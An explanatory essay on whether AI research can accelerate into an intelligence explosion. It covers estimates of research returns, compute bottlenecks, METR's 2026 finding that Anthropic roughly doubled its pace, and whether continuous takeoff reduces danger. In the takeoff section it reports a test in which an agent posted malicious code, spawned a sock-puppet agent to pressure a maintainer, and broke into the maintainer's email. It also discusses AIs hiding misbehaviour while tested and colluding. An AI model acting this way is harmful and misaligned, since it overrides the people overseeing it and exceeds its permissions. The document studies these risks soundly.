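Because people have done most AI research so far, economists estimate r from the history of human research and assume AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software became three times as efficient each year while research effort doubled, r would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

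Eth and Davidson collected rates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers as a measure of effort. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which means that r is probably above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares their range of 1 to 4 with other estimates. A follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden later in 2025 used a central value of 1.2 and a range extending well below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give higher values for language models than for computer vision. An earlier study by Ege Erdil and colleagues found a value below 1 for computer chess.

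| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

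Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The ranges are wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows how fast their software is improving. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. They assume that research effort, counting both staff and the chips used for experiments, has been tripling each year. The lowest estimate then gives an r of about 0.4, and the highest gives 2.1. They use a threefold gain, so their r is exactly 1.

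Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, focuses on the computation needed to run a model rather than train it, because this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. The main evidence is that models need less and less computation to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with estimates based on training, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The resulting r of 1.07 means that doubling total research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, and anything above 2 would be enough for acceleration.

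Tadepalli's range of 0.45 to 2.52 allows almost any outcome. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold gain would take about three months at the top of that range and about 300 years at the bottom.

### When more researchers are not enough

Tadepalli also criticises the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, many copies of a mediocre AI system might not produce the ideas of a better one.

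Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, meaning how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can handle, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can handle. Improving efficiency alone leaves the pace of research limited by the tasks that still need people, as Thorstad would expect. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with no increase in the number of researchers. Research keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

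To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of lengths among METR's tasks, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After allowing for the part of this progress that doesn't come from software, Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below it. The calculation assumes that long research tasks differ from short ones only in length, which may make automation look easier than it is.

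Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency growth is the most important input to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

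### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, even a high r might not produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether they can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

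The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer chips, but when it is below 1, research needs both. Suppose researchers and chips count equally, and a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips. At σ = 2, its research effort rises about thirtyfold. At σ = ½, it almost doubles, and adding even more researchers could never more than double it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion with σ below 1 would require improvements to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed human workforce could cause an explosion by itself. They consider this fairly implausible.

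They estimated σ from the way companies responded to prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. This suggests the companies could use computation in place of people, and gives a σ of 2.58.

But the most advanced models also grew enormously over those years. If researchers have to test ideas on models of nearly that size, the number of large experiments they can run matters more than the amount of computation. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

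The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same and the price of computation falls to a tenth of its current level. A company buys a hundred times as much computation per researcher, and its largest model also takes a hundred times as much computation to train.

| | Counting computation | Counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls to a tenth | Rises tenfold |
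| Amount per researcher | Rises a hundredfold | Unchanged |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

By the first count, the company bought much more of something that had become cheap. By the second, it did not cut back on something that had become ten times as expensive, as if nothing could replace it. Both counts are reasonable, because researchers test some ideas on small models and others only on large ones.

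If large experiments are essential, more efficient algorithms may not ease the shortage in the way Eth and Davidson hope. These algorithms make each experiment more powerful, but they improve the largest model by the same factor, so researchers still can't run any more experiments near its scale. AI researchers could get around the limit by becoming steadily better at predicting from small experiments what will work on a large model.

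The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different later estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate depends heavily on how the price of computation is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly below the threshold but too close to distinguish from it.

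An experiment inside an AI company could give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computation and comparing their progress. They note that AI labour would be cheaper to vary than human labour. To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the company would also have to vary the size of the experiments. It could limit some teams to small models, let others use large ones, and then test every team's improvements on a full-sized model. The higher estimate of σ would be closer to the truth if extra researchers made up for the missing large experiments, and the lower one would be closer if many of the improvements they found stopped working at full size.

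One result favours the lower estimate. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic progress was 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements apparently help only at large scale, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might discover methods they couldn't fully use.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

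The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued the sceptical case in September 2026 in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), a guest essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he thinks real research is harder than the tests suggest, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.

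Naam adds that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. If a company could no longer triple its staff and chips every year, AI might do more and more of its research while progress only continued at the old speed. So a growing share of research done by AI is not enough to show that the loop is speeding up progress.

Naam links his picture of the loop to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose calculation is the best reply to him. They multiply r by how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, and by how many points the index gains as software becomes more efficient. They take r to be 1 and estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

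Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers came to report a fourfold increase in their output. The reported increase works out to 9% per point, so the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true increase was twofold, the loop would have to be about 3.6 times as strong. If it was 1.5-fold, the loop would have to be about six times as strong, which is within Naam's range. His estimate is reasonable if AI has sped up research by roughly 50%, and too pessimistic if the speedup is much larger.

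An average over 16 points may also understate how strong the loop is now. Suppose the first 12 points raised output by half and the last four supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of those four would then have raised output by 28%, nearly twice what the loop needs to sustain itself. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect per point is growing. They conclude that the loop has not sustained itself so far but might soon.

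A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still multiplies the effect of what people put in. Naam estimates that the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop of that strength makes software progress 11 to 25% faster if staff and chips keep growing steadily. At half the necessary strength, it would double the speed.

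Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce "growth spurts". If two necessary steps each made up half the cost of training a model, and AI could improve only one of them, progress on that step might be explosive, but eliminating its cost entirely would only halve the total. Any further savings would have to come from the other step, at whatever pace people could find them.

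## How much is AI speeding up AI research in 2026?

Calculations of how strong the loop is have relied on what Anthropic's engineers said about their own output. In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate, concluding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, argued the next day that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and METR's figures can't show whether it will.

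### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

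The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the pace of improvement since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier pace.

| Calculation | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

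Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace. METR offered two explanations for the gap between this figure and the lower one of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at an unchanged pace. Anthropic was using Mythos internally by April 2026. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who saw only the public models could argue for such a jump.

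METR judged that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers described "signs of life", which METR thought suggested that such contributions could come soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it wasn't confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks.

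### How much of the evidence is public?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have the AECI scores and METR's judgment, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress that informed that judgment. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

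METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

The timing invited suspicion, because Anthropic was about to hold what the Associated Press called potentially the biggest public share offering ever. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, observes that the company had an interest in appearing to accelerate. That is a reason to be cautious about the figures it supplied, although its public report in August had ruled out a doubling more firmly than the private version did.

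### What Anthropic has said about itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. It also wrote that AI could not yet design and build its own successor, and that it was "not inevitable" that it would ever do so.

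Other figures rose faster. Tom's Hardware reports a recurring test in which each new model has to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. None of these numbers measures how fast the models improve. Code that runs 52 times as fast saves little time if researchers spend most of the day waiting for other things.

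In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

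The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research. In its filing for the share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

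### AI or more computing power?

Companies make models more capable partly by training them with more computing power, so METR checked whether that could explain the faster progress. It is confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Compute growth at the old rate had already contributed to the old pace of progress, so something else must have caused the speedup.

The acceleration could have causes other than AI. Anthropic might have hired faster, run more experiments or found a training method that worked unusually well. METR thinks such factors probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate.

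Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations of the loop came out close to even, disputes the 80%. Training compute goes into building a model, while research compute runs the experiments that show how to build it. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more research compute for them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research:

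software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and research compute both double relative to their old trends, progress also doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46%, less than half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

The distinction between AI's direct contribution and that of the extra chips matters for an explosion driven by software alone. If the doubling depended on buying chips, the loop would be weaker once Anthropic couldn't buy them fast enough. That would be true even if Anthropic needed the extra chips only because of AI, which would make AI an indirect cause of their contribution.

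### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, first argues in three steps that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be working about ten times faster.

Cotra separates algorithms from computing power. A model's capability depends on the product of the two, so their growth rates add. If they used to contribute equally, the old pace was 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling that to 4 while computing power still contributes 1 requires algorithms to contribute 3, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. She allows for a range of two to three times.

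Next, she assumes that labour and research compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress, and that only labour has sped up. This progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to multiply their work by more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months it would have to multiply their work by perhaps ten. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, which is worth far more than having ten times as many staff.

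She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that such answers were little evidence of the risk, partly because people find it hard to judge their own speedup. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speedup of this kind very unlikely.

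The multiple is also sensitive to Cotra's assumptions. The next table shows the labour her second step requires under three of them.

| Assumption | Algorithms improve twice as fast | Algorithms improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and research compute matter equally; only labour speeds up | 4 times the labour | 9 times |
| Greenblatt's formula; only labour speeds up | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
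| Labour and research compute rise together, as Tadepalli expects | 2 times | 3 times |

The extrapolation to superintelligence also assumes, as Cotra says explicitly, that the acceleration compounds, with each gain raising the pace again. The table below uses invented rules to show how much the result depends on this assumption. In every column, progress starts at twice the old pace.

| Progress made, in years at the old pace | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles after every two years' worth of progress | Pace doubles after every year's worth |
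|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 19.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 23.3 | 11.99 |

In the last column, any amount of progress fits within a year. This is Solomonoff's speed explosion again, and the minimum time needed to train a model would break the pattern well before the end. But a minimum of about a month would still allow several years' worth of progress in that year, compared with two years' worth if the pace stayed doubled.

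METR's main figure isn't evidence for any one column over the others, because it is an average since October 2025. A pace that jumped in the autumn and then stayed level could give the same average as one that climbed all year.

### Do the gains reach real research?

AECI, like most indexes, consists of tasks with clear answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that developers train models specifically on problems a computer can mark, so higher marks don't necessarily mean the models are better at research. He describes an experiment in which AI agents received the questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They persisted with approaches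 that had plainly stopped working and made poor use of feedback.

Those agents worked alone, whereas Anthropic's agents work with people who can tell them to start again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the doubling METR found, but stronger evidence against assuming that the work will soon need no humans.

Companies that write practice tasks for training AI systems, with simulated offices and marking schemes, form an industry worth about $10 billion, according to invertedpassion. Buying more of these tasks could raise models' scores without making research faster, although AI agents increasingly help to produce them.

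Ramez Naam had argued in September that the loop was far too weak. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of tasks that models complete in the companies' own work with the length predicted by the models' scores on the Epoch index. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length is 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

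Short tasks can still save a great deal of time if an engineer delegates dozens of them at once, so this gap is compatible with a doubling. Naam also found that OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which counts more against compounding than the gap does.

### Ahead of *AI 2027*, and far behind it

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), several of whom wrote the scenario, compare it with METR's findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Raising 2 to the power of 0.8, to match METR's 80%, gives 1.74.) By this measure, the world is five months ahead of the scenario.

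The size of the speedup surprised them. Daniel Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of the group, but his model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November 2026. Greenblatt had expected a speedup factor between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. Naam, however, finds that AI is far behind the scenario in the length of tasks it can complete. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths are more than 110 times what OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. Both comparisons can be right if AI speeds up research by doing many short pieces of work instead of completing long projects alone, as in the scenario.

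Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team with no AI.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
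| Extending the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives later dates if the speedup was only 1.2-fold in May. Several of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 doesn't depend entirely on that acceleration, although a jump from there to superintelligence within months would depend on it entirely.

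### Has AI research reached the crossover?

Bostrom's crossover requires AI to supply most of the effort. Whether AI already does depends on how one divides the credit for work that people and AI do together.

If Cotra is right that AI makes researchers ten times as fast, taking it away would remove nine-tenths of the effective labour, and Anthropic is well past the crossover. But if AI raises the pace of progress from 1 to 1.7, taking it away would remove 0.7 of 1.7, or 41%, and Anthropic hasn't quite reached the crossover. Taking away the people would probably slow progress much more, because METR found that AI can't yet handle the most important parts of training by itself.

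The superhuman researcher is a more practical test. A company has in effect passed the crossover if it would rather lose its people than its AI. Even Lifland and colleagues, who expect unusually fast progress, still put that point in the future. If the crossover is an interval, as Bostrom allowed, Anthropic appears to be some way into it in late 2026.

METR's estimate also bears on the rest of Bostrom's equation, in which progress can double because optimization power has doubled or because recalcitrance has halved. If AI caused most of the acceleration, most of it came from optimization power. A new training method that made improvements easier to find in late 2025 would instead count as a fall in recalcitrance.

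### A coming explosion or a one-off gain?

If programming takes half of a laboratory's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes twice as fast, then stays at that pace until AI improves at the other half of the work. Measuring this laboratory's progress for a year would show the same doubling as measuring the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

A one-off gain might not last because, by the reasoning in Cotra's third step, holding the doubled pace requires more and more help from AI. If that help stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate. If the pace stayed doubled through 2027 with no extra growth in staff or chips, that would mean AI's contribution was still rising.

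Tom Davidson, who helped develop the standard model of a software explosion, breaks the loop into three links in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have increased research labour a great deal.

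He has changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour keeps adding to total effort. A twofold speedup without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips, but not against his more moderate suspicion that a shortage of chips for experiments might cap progress at several times today's pace. He also suspects that some algorithms can be discovered only by training ever larger models, which AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't do.

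Davidson argues that if AI labour did not cause the faster progress, and hiring and experiments did not speed up much, then a given amount of research must have produced more than expected. Sceptics who doubt AI labour's role would then have to accept a stronger link from research effort to better AI, which would also strengthen the loop. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". In an earlier version of his post, he put the speedup from fully automating AI research at two to three times even without compounding.

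Several measurements could separate the two cases, most of which only the companies can make.

| Measurement | Result expected if the loop is compounding | Result expected from a one-off gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress in each quarter, on tests that are still hard | It keeps rising without faster growth in chips or staff | It levels off or falls back |
| Speedup added by each further point of capability | It stays large or grows | It shrinks |
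| Research compute per unit of progress | It falls as AI labour replaces experiments | It holds steady or rises |
| Speedup at each stage of building a model | The slowest stages speed up too | One or two stages stay at human speed |
| Open-ended research by AI agents working alone | Agents begin to choose good questions and abandon bad ideas | They improve mainly where a computer can check the answer |

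AI progress is becoming harder to measure as measuring it becomes more important. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer registered every improvement. On 20 November, METR's evaluators described the same problem with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If models have nearly mastered a test, a compounding loop would look like a one-off gain in their scores.

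METR's public report does not include figures for each stage of training, which would be especially useful because they could reveal a remaining bottleneck before it slowed the whole process. Similar access to OpenAI and Google would also help, since the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and nobody outside those companies knows whether their research has sped up as much as Anthropic's.

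## Is a continuous takeoff less dangerous than a sudden one?

A continuous takeoff gives more warning than a sudden one, which many people find reassuring, but how much the warning helps depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone can slow down in response. Anthropic's models, for example, have been improving about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate, while still passing through every intermediate level of ability.

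### What a jump would take away

If AI systems tend to deceive the people in charge of them, in a continuous takeoff this tendency would probably appear first in systems too weak to do much harm, and developers could study it there. In a sudden takeoff, the first system to show it might already be capable enough to get away with it.

People have already learned such lessons from weak systems. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's account of a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change. It also broke into the maintainer's email. People caught this agent, so developers can now look for the same behaviour in its successors.

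Lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones only if both fail in the same ways. A system that could tell when people were testing it might behave well until they could no longer stop it.

Ord gives two reasons why self-improvement could be dangerous even without a jump. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research, careful decisions inside companies or society's understanding of the technology. It could also let one badly aligned system corrupt all the later systems it helped build. People would then have to notice the problem in the weaker systems where it started, before those systems took over much of the research.

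### Bostrom on races

A jump would also favour a single winner. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. A project that used this lead to suppress all its competitors would create what he called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. That body could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI system.

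If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if a takeoff lasted months or years, so he looked at how far ahead the leader had been in six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First to succeed | Approximate lead in months |
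|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 |

All six leads are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The country that was behind often had help from spies and published research, and it also knew the thing could be done.

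The longest of these leads was the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and even that didn't give it control of the world. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the next guide in her series on the book, argued about whether the United States could have used the weapons to dominate everyone else. One thought it could have, by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. Bostrom's argument works only if a few months' lead in AI is worth more than a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was.

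Bostrom gave an example of how a takeoff lasting a year could still be dangerous. One project starts its takeoff six months before the next. Its AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the second project, which started in month 6 and moves at the same pace, won't reach the crossover until month 15. For three months, the leader has a superintelligence while its rival still depends mainly on human researchers. Bostrom thought the leader could use this time to disable its rivals for good.

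### How a smooth climb widens a lead

The example works without a jump, as long as the growth rate rises. If two projects each double their ability every year and one is three months behind, the leader is always 1.19 times as capable as the follower. If the growth rate rises, the same three-month lead makes that ratio larger over time. The next table shows two projects three months apart on Bostrom's 18-month curve, with ability at the crossover set to 1.

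| Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.2-fold |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.1-fold |
| 64 | 7.1 | 9-fold |
| 1,024 | 8.1 | 127-fold |

The follower is never more than three months behind, and neither project skips a level. But the leader becomes nine times as capable as the follower only twelve days before the curve reaches infinity, and Bostrom didn't expect the equation to hold that far. If there is a minimum generation time, growth might settle into an exponential, and the leader's advantage would stop widening at a size that depends on the doubling time. A three-month lead would make the leader 8 times as capable as the follower if ability doubled every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubled every week.

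Even a one-off speedup can widen the gap between a leader and its rivals. Suppose research goes ten times as fast once a company's AI reaches a certain level. A rival three months behind reaches that level three months later, and by then the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the leader had been selling its AI to the rival, both would have sped up on the same day, and the gap would have stayed at three months' worth of progress at the old pace, which the rival could now cover in nine days. A lead therefore widens much more if the leader keeps its best systems to itself.

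Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued for a similar conclusion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He was answering people who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade technology or steal it from each other. He later added a note that his original argument "made a big mistake". The arithmetic above doesn't depend on his argument, but it assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader, which the people he was answering deny.

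Being ahead of one rival is also a much smaller advantage than being able to outcompete the rest of the world combined. In Grace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to do that. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain, so the growth of AI companies since 2014 has weakened this objection. One reader objected that a project could dominate with less, by overpowering the world's armies or stealing what others produced. Christiano answered that governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to rob the world without serious consequences. He agreed that a very fast and unexpected change could give one project a decisive advantage.

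### How far ahead is anyone in late 2026?

Anthropic took about two months to overtake OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI roughly caught up about a week later. Bostrom's estimate of a few months' lead would make AI one of the closest races in his table.

Nobody with a lead this small has a decisive strategic advantage today. The small lead is weaker evidence about next year, because a gap that stays at three months can become much more valuable if progress accelerates. Public scores also leave out unreleased models and don't measure how many chips each company has. If two companies had equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AI researchers.

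Poor security may keep the gaps between AI companies small, but it also makes it harder for a company to stop. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. A capable intelligence service could presumably do at least as well. A company with a secure six-month lead could spend three months on safety and still be ahead, but it can't count on this if a rival could steal its methods at any time.

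### Warnings, rivals and time for rules

The best argument that a continuous takeoff is less dangerous is that people respond to what they see. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached real systems during testing. The following month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Someone in his position probably would not have written this in 2014, when the danger was purely theoretical.

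Rivals of similar strength could also keep each other in check. Grace pointed out that AI systems might be far more capable than humanity without dominating it, because different people would control different copies. A reader of her guide recalled a 2007 talk in which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed that AI systems should police each other under a shared constitution, since people would think too slowly to do it. This would work less well if the systems had similar training and shared the same faults. Rival systems would also have to side with people rather than with each other.

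Competition also makes it harder to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, the race to build it risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They call the situation a trust dilemma, meaning that each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. It would be a prisoner's dilemma if each side did better by racing whatever the other did.

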